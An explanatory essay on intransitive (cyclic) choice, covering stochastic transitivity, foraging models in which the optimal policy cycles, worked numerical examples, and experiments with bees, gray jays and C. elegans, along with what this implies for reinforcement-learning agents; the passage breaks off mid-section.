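# How training environments could produce intransitive but adaptive choice in learned agents

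## What intransitive choice is and when it can be called adaptive

Choice is intransitive when an agent chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, a pattern usually called a cycle. Economists, psychologists and behavioural ecologists (biologists who study how behaviour serves survival and reproduction) have looked for cycles in people and animals for decades, and occasionally they find a clear one. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports that nematode worms preferred the smell of trimethylthiazole to that of isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. The researchers had to search for the doses that produced such a robust cycle. At those doses, no ranking of the three smells fits the worms' choices.

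Many AI systems now learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and a training procedure strengthens the ones that earn reward. Could this training also produce cycles? If it did, would the cycles be a fault, or a sign that the system had learned something useful about its training environment?

### Rankings and choice probabilities

Preferences are transitive if an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A cycle, in which the agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, violates this rule. Economists rely on transitivity because it lets them describe an agent by a utility function, which assigns a number to every option. *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers, 2006) defines this function so that u(A) is at least as large as u(B) exactly when the agent prefers A to B or is indifferent between them. No such function can represent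 a cycle, because u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A) would make u(A) larger than itself.

Under a related rule, regularity, adding an option to a menu (the set of options open to the agent at one choice) should never raise the probability that the agent chooses an option already on it. In an old example from the economist Gerard Debreu, retold by Rieskamp and colleagues, a music lover tends to pick a recording of Beethoven's Eighth Symphony over one of a Debussy quartet. When a second recording of the same symphony is added, the two Beethoven recordings split the choices that went to the first, and the Debussy becomes the most frequent single choice. This reverses the order of the original two, but it need not violate regularity, because neither has to be chosen more often than before. Regularity would fail if the second Beethoven recording made the music lover choose the first one more often.

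Both rules assume that preferences hold still, and real ones waver. Rieskamp and colleagues describe an experiment in which the economist John Hey put the same hundred choices between gambles to 53 people in each of five sessions. Not one of them chose identically in the first two. So researchers restate transitivity in terms of probabilities. Write P(A,B) for the probability that the agent picks A from the pair A and B. Two versions are standard, and they differ a good deal in strictness:

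- Weak stochastic transitivity: if P(A,B) ≥ 0.5 and P(B,C) ≥ 0.5, then P(A,C) ≥ 0.5.
- Strong stochastic transitivity: under the same conditions, P(A,C) is at least as large as the larger of P(A,B) and P(B,C).

People's preferences among three gambles in a 1992 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues pass the weak test but fail the strong one. Gamble A gave a 29% chance of $3, gamble B a 5% chance of $17.50, and gamble C a 9% chance of $9.70, so each was worth about 87 cents on average. Rieskamp and colleagues calculated the rates below from people's ratings of how strongly they preferred one gamble to the other.

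| Pair | Rate of choosing the first | Weak test | Strong test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0.59 | | |
| B or C | 0.72 | | |
| A or C | 0.51 | needs 0.50: passes | needs 0.72: fails |

Mellers and Karen Biagini later proposed that the chances of winning B and C are so similar that people ignore them and compare the prizes, which makes $17.50 look much better than $9.70. Gamble A's chance of winning isn't that close to either of the others. The attribute that counts most therefore depends on the pair, which is enough to make choices fail the strong test without forming a cycle.

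Only a failure of the weak test is a cycle in the choice rates, so a claim that some creature is "intransitive" can mean just that it fails the strong test, without any cycle. Failures of the strong test are common. Rieskamp and colleagues cite one study of gambles with violations in 25% of all triples, and another, in which people picked the celebrity they would rather talk to for an hour, with violations in 46%. Evidence for failures of the weak test is thin by comparison, as *Boundedly rational expected utility theory* notes in summarizing the same review. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* also describes intransitive triples as relatively scarce.

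### Why economists treat a cycle as a fault

Economists' first objection to intransitive preferences is that they don't rank the options. Veit (2024), in *What to make of intransitive preferences?*, traces this objection to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose 1944 theory can assign utilities only to an agent whose preferences obey its axioms, including transitivity. Without a ranking, "better" has no settled meaning over the whole set of options, and someone who wanted to give the agent its favourite would not know which option to choose. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared preference with length. If "longer than" ran in a circle, it would be hard to say what measuring a length could mean. Cyclic preferences also seem to create a practical risk, the money pump, in which a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, returns it to its starting point with less money. Song,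 Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, give this risk as one reason for testing 20 language models for transitivity.

Veit reports that Paul Anand objected to Davidson's comparison and offered one with sports teams instead. The top team in a league can lose regularly to a lower team whose line-up suits the match, and this doesn't make the league table contradictory. Pairwise contests therefore need not reflect a single underlying quantity. The reply seems right, but it shows only that cycles are conceivable and gives no reason to think that an agent gains anything by having them.

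Whether an agent could gain depends on the standard of success. In a 2006 essay that Veit takes up, the behavioural ecologist Alex Kacelnik distinguished three meanings of "rational". Philosophers and psychologists mostly mean sound reasoning, in which the agent forms its beliefs for appropriate reasons. Economists mean consistent choice, of the sort that a utility function can summarize. Biologists mean behaviour that maximizes fitness (roughly, an animal's expected contribution to later generations), regardless of the mental process that produces it.

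The worms fail the economist's standard, and it would be odd to hold them to the philosopher's. Testing them with three smells in a dish can't show whether they meet the biologist's standard, which depends on what the same responses do for a worm in its natural surroundings. For an artificial agent, the reward it collects during training is a close counterpart to fitness. If an animal can choose in a cycle and still have high fitness, this raises the question of whether a program can choose in a cycle and still earn high reward.

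### When the state or the options change

Some cycles are easy to explain under any of these standards. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik, 2004) describes a diner who prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee just after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later. Her choices form a cycle, but her state has changed between them. State here means any condition of the agent or its surroundings that affects what an option is worth now, such as hunger. She may still rank all three options consistently at each moment.

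An option can also change while keeping the same name. The same paper describes a guest who takes a mango from a bowl of many mangoes and one apple, because taking the last apple would be rude, but takes an apple when the bowl holds equal numbers of each. A cycle is evidence that an agent is inconsistent only if both the state and the options stay the same from one choice to the next.

Choices that are transitive in each of a chooser's states can form a cycle when they are pooled across states. *Transitivity of Preferences*, by Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, gives the example of a doctoral student who repeatedly offers his adviser two of three meeting places: the alumni center (A), the business library (B) and the coffee shop (C). She picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time, which violates weak stochastic transitivity. She always picks the place nearest to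 where she has just taught, so her order is A, B, C on Mondays; B, C, A on Wednesdays; and C, A, B on Fridays. The cycle appears only when the student pools the days.

We can check whether pooling could explain a given set of numbers. Suppose an agent has some complete ranking at every moment, though perhaps a different one at different moments. Whenever it ranks A above B and B above C, it must also rank A above C. The first two hold together at least P(A,B) + P(B,C) − 1 of the time, so P(A,C) must be at least that. For the adviser, this minimum is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1 = 1/3, which is exactly how often she picks A over C. Now take a second adviser from the same story, who picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90%, and A over C 70%. His choices look far more sensible and pass the weak test, but the minimum for A over C is 80%, so no mixture of rankings can produce his numbers, however he moves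 around campus.

So neither passing nor failing a weak test proves whether an agent has a ranking at each moment. This problem is especially likely in animal experiments. A researcher can tell a person what the options are, but an animal has to sample them, and Schuck-Paim and colleagues point out that sampling can leave it hungrier or better fed. Programs are easier to test in this respect because a researcher can often restore them to the same internal state before every choice.

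If every change in circumstances made an option a different one, coffee chosen instead of lamb would be a different option from coffee chosen instead of ice cream. No choices could then form a cycle, and transitivity would rule nothing out. A sensible restriction is to count a difference in circumstances only where it changes what the option is worth to the agent, in food, money or reward. Hunger and distance clearly qualify. The mere presence of another option on the menu is a harder case, and much of the argument about adaptive cycles depends on whether it counts.

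### Three senses of "adaptive"

Behavioural ecologists often judge the rule behind a choice rather than the single choice. Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments*, define ecological rationality as the fit between a decision rule and the statistical structure of the environment where it evolved. Schuck-Paim and colleagues extend the idea to rules that an individual acquires during its life, as learned agents do. An ecologically rational rule does well on average in the environment where it evolved or was learned, but it may still do badly on particular occasions. On this view, "the cycle is adaptive" can mean three different things.

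In the strongest sense, intransitive choice is adaptive when the best possible policy itself produces cyclic choices. A policy is the rule, fixed or learned, by which an agent turns observations into actions. McNamara, Trimmer and Houston's *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* defends a claim of this kind with a foraging model in which an animal that maximizes its rate of food gain can violate transitivity. The University of Bristol's announcement of that work, *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*, gives an example with fruit. Even if an animal does best to take an orange over a banana and a banana over an apple, it may not do best to take an orange over an apple. Each fruit takes a different time to handle, and time used on one is unavailable for whatever turns up next. Houston (2007) shows that an option can matter even when the animal doesn't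 take it, because its presence may act as insurance against a run of bad luck.

Fawcett and colleagues reconcile intransitive choice with the theorems that tie maximizing to transitivity by arguing that the axioms of rational choice apply to one-off choices. One such choice could be between entire policies, each specifying what to do in every situation that might arise in a lifetime. An ideal forager would rank those policies transitively. The top-ranked policy then generates many small choices between food items, and the theorems don't require those choices to be transitive.

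A sceptic can object that, as in the lamb and coffee case, the options were never the same, because A offered beside B comes with a different future from A offered beside C. I think this describes such models fairly, and it means the forager is not deeply inconsistent. Distinguishing the options this way also meets the restriction above, because the futures differ in food. But an observer who records only menus and choices will still record a cycle, and predictions based on a ranking of food items will be wrong.

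A more modest claim is that a cycle is part of the best policy available to a limited or noisy agent. Rieskamp and colleagues suggest that violations of consistency might well be adaptive when time, knowledge or resources are scarce. An agent that cannot work out exactly what each option is worth may do better by using the other options on the menu to inform its estimate. *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* takes this approach and cites a similar argument that people bring prior expectations to a lottery, and that reversals follow from properly taking those expectations into account. These results mainly concern preferences that reverse when the menu changes, and extending them to a full three-way cycle requires a further argument.

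A result about limited agents is easily mistaken for one about ideal agents, as Fawcett and colleagues show with a model by Waksberg and co-workers. In that model, choosers that violate regularity could outcompete rational ones. However, none of the competing rules could take account of the animal's current energy reserves. The optimal rule does, so the irregular rule never competed against it. If real animals can sense their own reserves, as hungry animals plainly do to some degree, the model does not explain why irregular choice would have evolved. The result might still be right for an agent that had no access to its reserves.

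The weakest claim is that the cycle is a by-product of a rule that works well elsewhere, and has no benefit of its own. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*, observe that several rules may perform well in the environment where they evolved but differ in a new one, such as a laboratory, where some may do very badly. Laboratory tests of choice are often environments of this kind. Fawcett and colleagues note that the options in such tests carry no information about what the animal will meet next, but the animal may respond as if they did. By-product cycles are therefore harmless only while the agent remains in the kind of environment that shaped its rule.

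This claim is also the easiest to misuse, since almost any mistake might be a side effect of something useful. Fawcett and colleagues therefore ask that an adaptive explanation predict where a bias should be strongest. For example, they expect some biases to be stronger in animals that live on clumped, short-lived foods such as fruit and nectar than in grazers, whose food is steady and widespread.

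The three claims lead to different expectations for artificial agents. More computing power should reduce cycles that come from noise or poor estimates. It should not reduce cycles that are part of the best possible policy, and might make them more pronounced. By-product cycles should fade once training includes situations in which they hurt the agent's performance. Evidence that a system cycles is therefore a poor guide to whether its successors will, unless one also knows the cause.

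### Reinforcement learning in outline

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by repeated trial. At each step it receives an observation, which is the information it gets about its situation, and its policy selects an action. The environment then returns a reward, a number that scores the result. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The goal is normally to maximize the expected value of total reward over time, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁ is the next reward and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. For a language model, the reward may come from people's ratings of its answers or from a program that checks them.

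That formula has no term for consistency between choices. An agent will come to choose as though from a ranking if doing so earns more reward, or if its network happens to learn that way.

An agent usually observes only part of its situation. The part that affects the outcome but that the agent cannot observe is the hidden state. Fawcett and colleagues describe a simple environment that switches between two conditions, such as plentiful and scarce food, with a fixed chance of switching at each step. If that chance is one in ten in either direction, each condition lasts ten steps on average, so the current condition is a decent predictor of the next few steps. An agent that cannot see the condition directly has to infer it from evidence such as its recent rewards or its own energy level. The menu can also be evidence, if some options tend to appear together when food is scarce.

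The last notion is the training distribution, which is the range of situations in which an agent trains and how often each occurs. Suppose a developer trains a program to pick meeting places for the adviser on her campus, rewarding it more for shorter walks. The program sees the two places on offer but not the day of the week. The student offers A or B only on Mondays, B or C only on Wednesdays, and A or C only on Fridays. The program will learn to pick A over B, B over C, and C over A. This cycle earns the highest reward possible, whereas any fixed ranking of the three places would send the adviser to the farther one on at least one of those days. If the student then offers all three pairs on a Monday, the program still picks C over A, although A is next door and C is the farthest of the three. This time, neither the state nor the options have changed between choices.

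## Mathematical models in which the best policy is intransitive

The program that picks meeting places on the adviser's campus chooses in a cycle because each pair of places is offered on a different day of the week, with different distances. Behavioural ecologists have built models with a similar structure, in which the options available to an animal are evidence about the food it will find later. The best policy in these models includes a cycle, because following any fixed ranking of the options would leave the animal hungrier or more likely to die.

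### An option that works as insurance

Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization*, based their argument on options that an animal doesn't choose now but can use after a run of bad luck. Fawcett and colleagues explain the reasoning for a forager whose feeding places differ in both food and danger, with the richer places often more dangerous. A well-fed forager should go where predators are fewest, while one close to starving should go where it is most likely to eat, however dangerous it is. Between these extremes, the best place depends on how much harm a few failures would do, which depends on what other options the forager has. A rich but dangerous place is therefore useful even to an animal that is avoiding it, because without that reserve the animal may have to take more risks earlier to keep its energy at a safe level.

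Some invented numbers show how this can produce a cycle. An animal has to survive two days. It starts with two units of energy, uses one unit a day, and starves if it ends a day with none. Finding food adds one unit. There are three feeding places:

| Place | Chance that a predator kills the animal | Chance of finding food otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Thicket | 0% | 40% |
| Hedge | 5% | 50% |
| Field | 10% | 90% |

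Only two of the places are open, the same two on both days. On the second day, an animal that ate on the first has two units again and cannot starve, so it goes to the safer place. An animal that did not eat has one unit left and must find food, so it goes where it is most likely to both escape predators and eat. The probability of doing both is 0.40 in the thicket, 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.475 at the hedge, and 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81 in the field.

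With these figures we can compare the chances of surviving both days for each choice on the first:

- Thicket or hedge: starting in the thicket gives 0.40 × 1 + 0.60 × 0.475 = 0.685. Starting at the hedge gives 0.95 × (0.50 × 1 + 0.50 × 0.475) = 0.701, so the hedge is better.
- Hedge or field: starting at the hedge gives 0.95 × (0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.81) = 0.836. Starting in the field gives 0.90 × (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.81) = 0.842, so the field is better.
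- Thicket or field: starting in the thicket gives 0.40 × 1 + 0.60 × 0.81 = 0.886. Starting in the field gives 0.90 × (0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.81) = 0.883, so the thicket is better.

The animal should choose the hedge over the thicket, the field over the hedge, and the thicket over the field. Its reserves and the number of days ahead are the same for all three choices, unlike the appetite of the diner, which changes between courses. The thicket is a poor bet when the alternative is the hedge, because an animal that goes hungry in the thicket has less than an even chance of surviving the next day. It is a good bet when the alternative is the field, because a hungry animal can go to the field and survive four times out of five.

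The cycle occurs only if the options persist. If the animal faced the same places on the second day regardless of what it met on the first, each first-day choice would give it a fixed chance of survival, and always choosing the highest chance could not produce a cycle.

The same example violates regularity. If all three places are open on both days, starting in the thicket gives 0.886, in the field 0.883 and at the hedge 0.860, so the animal goes to the thicket. With only the thicket and the hedge open, it goes to the hedge. Opening the field therefore raises the probability of choosing the thicket from zero to one, although the animal doesn't go to the field on the first day. Pete Trimmer's *Optimal behaviour can violate the principle of regularity* (2013) established this sort of result for animals whose best choice depends on their current state. An option that an animal would never take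 in its present state can still affect which option it should take. Trimmer also found that regularity can fail over a wider range of conditions when options do not always persist, so the two-day example assumes perfect persistence only for convenience.

### Options that vanish and reappear

The 2014 model by McNamara and colleagues leaves out starvation and predators, and its forager aims only to maximise its long-term rate of energy gain. The University of Bristol presents the result as more general than earlier work, which relied on changes in the individual's state. A sceptic could therefore attribute the earlier intransitive choices to the rise and fall of the animal's energy reserves as it forages.

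Huneman and Martens (2017) explain in *The behavioural ecology of irrational behaviours* that each food in the model has an energy content and a handling time, during which the forager can take nothing else. Each food also has some probability of disappearing and some probability of reappearing, neither of which depends on whether the forager eats it. The forager therefore has to consider the food in front of it, the chance that this food will soon be gone, and the chance that something better will turn up while it is busy.

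We can write the forager's problem in one line. Let g be the highest long-run rate of gain the forager can achieve, and let e and h be the energy and handling time of a food. From any menu, the forager should take the food with the highest value of

e − g × h + (expected advantage of the menu it will face h seconds later).

The term g × h is the energy the forager would normally gain in the time it takes to handle the food. The "advantage" of a menu is how much more total energy the forager can expect if it starts from that menu than from an average one.

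The Bristol announcement gives two premises for the result. Current options must indicate what will be available in the near future, and at least one option must take a different time to handle. The formula shows why the result needs both. If menus did not persist, the last term would be the same for every food on every menu, so the foods could be ranked by e − g × h, which is fixed for each food. If all foods took equally long to handle, the forager would face the same likely menus afterwards whichever food it took, so it should simply rank foods by energy. When menus persist and handling times differ, the last term depends on the food and the menu together, so a food may have no single value that applies across menus.

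Huneman and Martens reduce the model to a case that a reader can check by hand. A slow food gives 20 units of energy in 20 units of time, a rich food gives 18 in 10, and a staple gives 8 in 5. The slow food and the rich food vanish after one unit of time, so the forager has to take them at once or not at all. The staple, if present at the start, stays for good, and a food that is absent at the start never appears. Over 20 units of time, the forager can expect the following:

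| Foods on offer | Energy from each first choice | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Slow, staple | Slow: 20. Staple four times: 32 | Staple |
| Staple, rich | Staple four times: 32. Rich, then staple twice: 34 | Rich |
| Rich, slow | Rich, then nothing: 18. Slow: 20 | Slow |

So the forager takes the slow food over the rich one, the rich one over the staple, and the staple over the slow one. When all three are available, it takes the rich food and then two helpings of the staple, so adding the staple switches its first choice from slow to rich. The Bristol announcement gives the similar example of a property developer who buys, renovates and sells one house at a time. Because the houses take different times to renovate, the developer may be right to prefer house B to house A when only those two are for sale, but do best to buy A when house C is also for sale.

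This version has a weakness that the original lacks. It counts energy over only 20 units of time, and a forager that eats the rich food in the last pair is then idle for half of that time, so a reader might suspect that the cut-off causes the cycle.

### A worked example without a time limit

The following example, constructed for illustration, removes the cut-off. It takes its assumptions from the standard prey model of foraging theory. In that model, as described in the textbook chapter *Optimal Foraging*, the forager tries to maximize long-term energy gain per unit of time and cannot search while handling an item.

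Each search takes 1 second. Food A gives 12 units of energy and takes 12 seconds to eat, food B gives 4 in 2 seconds, and food C gives 2 in 1 second. A and B each turn up on 10% of searches, independently of each other, and C turns up on every search. There are three separate worlds, each with just two of the foods. When only one food turns up, the forager eats it. When both turn up, it can eat only one before searching again.

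The forager should eat whichever item gives it the higher long-run rate, which is the average energy per search divided by the average time per search, counting both searching and eating. In the world with A and B, both turn up on 1% of searches, A alone on 9%, B alone on 9%, and nothing on the remaining 81%. A forager that takes A when it finds both eats A on 10% of searches and B on 9%. If it takes B instead, it eats A on 9% and B on 10%. The other two worlds are simpler because C is always there.

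| World | Food taken when both turn up | Energy per search | Seconds per search | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A,B} | A | 0.10 × 12 + 0.09 × 4 = 1.56 | 1 + 0.10 × 12 + 0.09 × 2 = 2.38 | **0.655** |
| {A,B} | B | 0.09 × 12 + 0.10 × 4 = 1.48 | 1 + 0.09 × 12 + 0.10 × 2 = 2.28 | 0.649 |
| {B,C} | B | 0.10 × 4 + 0.90 × 2 = 2.20 | 1 + 0.10 × 2 + 0.90 × 1 = 2.10 | **1.048** |
| {B,C} | C | 2.00 | 1 + 1 = 2.00 | 1.000 |
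| {A,C} | A | 0.10 × 12 + 0.90 × 2 = 3.00 | 1 + 0.10 × 12 + 0.90 × 1 = 3.10 | 0.968 |
| {A,C} | C | 2.00 | 1 + 1 = 2.00 | **1.000** |

The forager does best by choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. Its reserves do not matter, the foods never change, and it can forage indefinitely.

This happens because the forager's average gain per second differs between worlds. While it eats, the forager can't look for anything else, so it gives up what it would gain on average in that time. In {A,B}, where most searches turn up nothing, the average is only 0.655 units per second. Eating A takes 12 seconds, so the forager gives up 7.87 units to get 12, a net gain of 4.13, compared with 2.69 for B. In {A,C}, where there is always something to eat, the average is 1.000, so the forager gives up 12 units to eat A and its net gain is zero. The net gain from C is 1. In {B,C}, the average is 1.048, and the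 net gain is 1.90 from B and 0.95 from C.

At any fixed value of time, the three foods have an ordinary ranking. A beats B if a second is worth less than 0.8 units, A beats C if it is worth less than about 0.91, and B beats C if it is worth less than 2. The order is therefore A, B, C below 0.8, B, A, C between 0.8 and about 0.91, and B, C, A from there up to 2. The value of time in the poor world {A,B} falls in the first range, while in the other two worlds it falls well within the third. An observer who combines choices from all three worlds is joining parts of two different rankings, which together form a cycle.

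A forager with all three foods in one world would therefore not cycle. It would gain 1.048 units a second by ignoring A, and its ranking would be B, C, A. The cycle depends on each pair of foods being tied to a particular future. In this example the pair identifies the world with certainty, whereas in the model of McNamara and colleagues the available options only make some futures more likely than others.

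A forager can follow the best policy without understanding any of this. Each pair of foods occurs in only one world, so a rule that picks one food from each pair is enough. The same is true of a program whose reward equals the energy it gathers. If a developer trained one such program in all three worlds, the cyclic policy would earn the highest reward in each.

### Real intransitivity or an artefact of description

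The cycle disappears if we name each option by its world as well as its food. There are then six options instead of three, and the long-run rates put them in order:

1. B in {B,C}: 1.048
2. C in {B,C} and C in {A,C}: 1.000 each
3. A in {A,C}: 0.968
4. A in {A,B}: 0.655
5. B in {A,B}: 0.649

In every world, the forager takes whichever of its two options is higher on this list. The relabelling is fair because the worlds differ in how much the forager gets to eat.

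Some critics deny that the choices are intransitive at all. In Nature News' *Why 'irrational' choices can be rational* (2014), the economist Herbert Gintis praised the paper by McNamara and colleagues but saw "nothing anomalous or even surprising" in its results. On his account, the choices only seem to violate transitivity, because there are more than three options once the modeller includes the chances of foods appearing and disappearing.

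Huneman and Martens make the argument in more detail, starting from an example by the economist Amartya Sen. A distant acquaintance invites you to tea and you accept. He then adds that you could also have cocaine, and you decide to stay at home. The extra option has reversed your choice between tea and home, which makes sense because you also learned something about your host from the offer. Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura deal with such cases by separating the objects of choice from the objects of preference. You choose between "tea" and "home", but your preferences are over more detailed options, such as tea in a house that you presume to be free of cocaine or tea in a house where people use it.

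Huneman and Martens apply the same distinction to their three foods. The forager chooses between foods, but it values the whole sequence of meals that follows. These sequences have a simple order from best to worst: the rich food and then two helpings of the staple (34 units), the staple four times (32), the slow food (20), and the rich food followed by nothing (18). Taking the rich food leads to the best sequence when the staple is available and the worst when it isn't.

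McNamara and colleagues disagree, writing that "it can be adaptive for these principles to be broken", meaning transitivity and the rule that irrelevant alternatives should not affect a choice. In their favour, experimenters offer animals foods and usually hope to find a ranking of foods. The longer list of options also satisfies transitivity trivially. Transitivity restricts an agent only when three options are compared with each other in pairs. In the worked example, A in {A,B} is only ever compared with B in {A,B}, and the same goes for the other two worlds. No three of the six options are ever compared in this way, so no choice between foods could have violated transitivity.

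The redescribed account still makes other predictions. A forager that could choose where to live should prefer {B,C} to {A,C} and {A,C} to {A,B}. If extra food in the world {A,B} made a second worth more than 0.8 units, the forager should switch from A to B. An animal that simply had circular tastes would have no reason to do either. But these predictions come from the arithmetic of energy and time, not from transitivity alone.

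The critics seem to be right about the forager itself, though whether a trader could exploit it with a money pump is a separate question. But their argument does not justify the common practice of testing an animal on A and B, then on B and C, and inferring how it will choose between A and C. That inference fails in the worked example however we describe the options.

The redescription is also harder to defend when the current menu does not predict later ones. Suppose an experimenter takes the forager out of its three worlds and offers it pairs of foods, with each menu unrelated to the next. If the forager keeps its old habits, it will choose in the same cycle but will now get less food as a result. We could still save transitivity by describing each option in terms of the future the forager expects, as in "tea in a house that you presume to be free of cocaine". But unless we had evidence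 of those expectations other than the choices themselves, we could explain away any cycle this way. Huneman and Martens do not explain away every cycle. They accept that natural selection can produce truly irrational choices as by-products of useful rules, but they doubt that it ever favours irrational choice directly.

Tanya Latty, a behavioural ecologist who has studied food choice in slime moulds, suggested to Nature News how such by-products might arise. Foraging animals rarely encounter all their options at once. They usually have to decide whether to spend time on the item they have found or keep looking, so their decision rules may not have evolved for choosing between two items presented side by side in a laboratory.

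The models also complicate the check on pooled choices from the adviser's campus, which set a minimum of P(A,B) + P(B,C) − 1 for P(A,C). For the worked forager, this minimum is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, but P(A,C) is actually 0. The check would therefore rule out any mixture of rankings, even though the forager has a consistent ranking in each world. The check fails because it assumes that the mixture is the same for every pair, whereas here each pair appears in a different world.

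### What the models prove

The worked example proves that an agent can maximize a single quantity without ranking the options it chooses between. The models are much less useful for estimating how often intransitive cycles occur.

The conditions for an intransitive best policy need not be highly unusual. In the worked example, the cycle persists as long as A and B each turn up on fewer than about 18% of searches. If each turns up on 20%, time in {A,B} becomes too valuable to spend on A, and taking B gives 0.819, compared with 0.817 for taking A. The forager then takes B over A, B over C, and C over A, which fits the ranking B, C, A.

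The benefit of cycling can be very small, however. Even with the original numbers, a forager that stuck to the ranking B, C, A would choose correctly in two worlds and lose about 1% of its intake in the third, where the two foods turn up together only once in a hundred searches. In the two-day example, an animal that followed the best fixed ranking would choose the field over the thicket and lower its chance of survival from 0.886 to 0.883. If learning or following a separate rule for each pair reduced intake or survival even slightly, the fixed ranking would do better. Other numbers would make the benefit of cycling larger, but anyone who claims that cycles evolved for this benefit has to show that it exceeds those losses.

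The models also identify the best policy without showing that any process would find it. Fawcett and colleagues explain that simple models of this type assume that evolution has adapted the individual to how likely conditions are to change, and that the individual can see what conditions are now. A 2012 simulation of state-dependent valuation dropped the second assumption, but most of this work assumes a forager with nothing left to learn.

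To tell whether these models apply in nature, researchers would need to know how long real foods persist, how long they take to handle and how well one food predicts another. Fawcett and colleagues call for this kind of detailed information. Existing experiments give little sign that cycles are common. Regenwetter and colleagues re-examined the psychologist Amos Tversky's 1969 study of intransitive preferences and more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and found that the data from many of them are consistent with transitive preferences. This is only weak evidence against the models, which predict cycles only when the available options carry information about the future and handling times differ. Cycles found in an experiment wouldn't strongly support the models either, because they could result from error. Trimmer, a co-author of the 2014 paper, told Nature News that plain error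 is "a very simple explanation" for much behaviour that looks irrational.

A better test would vary how persistent the options are and see whether choices change accordingly. Latty proposed training animals to forage for items with different probabilities of disappearing and reappearing. Fawcett and colleagues suggested exposing separate groups of animals to different patterns of environmental change, or breeding fruit flies or nematodes under such patterns for many generations.

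With artificial agents, the developer controls how long options persist and how much time each one takes, so the equivalent experiment should be easier. The models also imply that some training environments could not produce this kind of cycle. Suppose a program makes a series of choices, each scored immediately, and no choice affects what comes next or when. The last term in the forager's formula is then the same for every option, as is the time each takes, so the best policy is to pick the option with the highest immediate reward. If each option's expected reward is also the same on every menu, that policy follows a single ranking of the options. A cycle could be optimal in such an environment only if the menu were evidence about something that changes the rewards, as it is on the adviser's campus.

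## Animal experiments that test for cycles

The foraging models show that an animal could gain from choosing in a cycle. To find out whether any animal does, experimenters usually offer three or more options many times in every possible pair and check whether the choices fit a single ranking. Some of these experiments have found cycles and others have not. The result depends largely on how the options differed and on what the animal had eaten before it chose.

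### Bees and jays

In Shafir's *Intransitivity of preferences in honey bees* (1994), fifteen bees chose between artificial flowers that differed in depth and in how much sugar water they gave. Three bees preferred flower A to B, B to C, C to D, and D to A. Shafir took this as support for the idea that bees compare flowers on one attribute at a time, without giving each flower a value of its own. For example, a bee might ignore a small difference in depth and choose the flower with more sugar water, but still avoid a flower that is much deeper than the alternative. The choices of the other twelve bees fit both this account and one in which each flower has its own value.

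Bateson (2002) cites these bees together with gray jays, which Thomas Waite tested in Ontario. Gray jays store food for the winter. Twelve semi-tame wild birds chose between two wire-mesh tubes, and each bird made fifty choices for each pair of options:

| Option | Raisins | Distance into the tube |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 28 cm |
| B | 2 | 42 cm |
| C | 3 | 56 cm |

A jay deep inside a tube presumably feels more exposed to predators, so the larger rewards came with more apparent danger. On average, the birds chose A over B 71% of the time and B over C 82% of the time, but A over C only 48% of the time. These averages clearly violate strong stochastic transitivity. The evidence for a cycle is weaker, because the birds as a group were close to indifferent between A and C. Five of the twelve birds chose C more often than A. Three of those preferences pass an ordinary significance test, but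 none does after a correction for testing twelve birds.

Neither result rules out a ranking that shifts over time, like the adviser's. Regenwetter and colleagues checked many sets of human and animal data against the limits that shifting rankings would impose, and found violations only about as often as the 5% expected by chance. For the bees, any single ranking can agree with at most three of the four preferences in the cycle, so shifting rankings could explain the cycle unless the four rates average more than 75%.

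The formula from the adviser's campus example also applies to the jays. Given their average rates for the other two pairs, they should take A over C at least 71 + 82 − 100 = 53% of the time, slightly more than the 48% observed. Eight of the twelve birds fall below their own minimum, but most of these shortfalls are small enough to be sampling error. The shortfall is harder to explain for one bird, which took B over C all fifty times and A over B 78% of the time. It should have taken A over C at least 78% of the time, but did so only 48% of the time.

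Even this bird may not have been in the same state throughout. Each jay finished one pair of options before starting the next. The average rates imply that a jay stored about 65 raisins while choosing between A and B, but over 100 with either of the other pairs. Waite balanced the order of the pairs across birds, which evens out the number of raisins stored before each test but not the number stored during it.

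### A cycle in the worm's sense of smell

The best evidence for a cycle comes from the nematode *C. elegans*. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* compared 28 options, two at a time. The options were several doses of five smells and two salts, plus a plain buffer. In each test, 100 to 200 worms started at the centre of a dish with two substances placed around the edge, and the researchers counted how many went to each.

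The worms mostly behaved as if each option had a fixed value. In more than 85% of pairs, they preferred the option that attracted them more strongly when offered alone. The researchers could confidently classify 243 triples of different substances, and only 3% of these were full cycles. They then adjusted the doses of one promising trio to get the robust cycle, in which worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole.

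Pooling could explain this cycle, as it did the adviser's, if different worms had different rankings. To test this, the researchers had the few worms that had chosen trimethylthiazole choose again. Worms with a lasting preference for trimethylthiazole should have gone back to it, but this group significantly preferred diacetyl.

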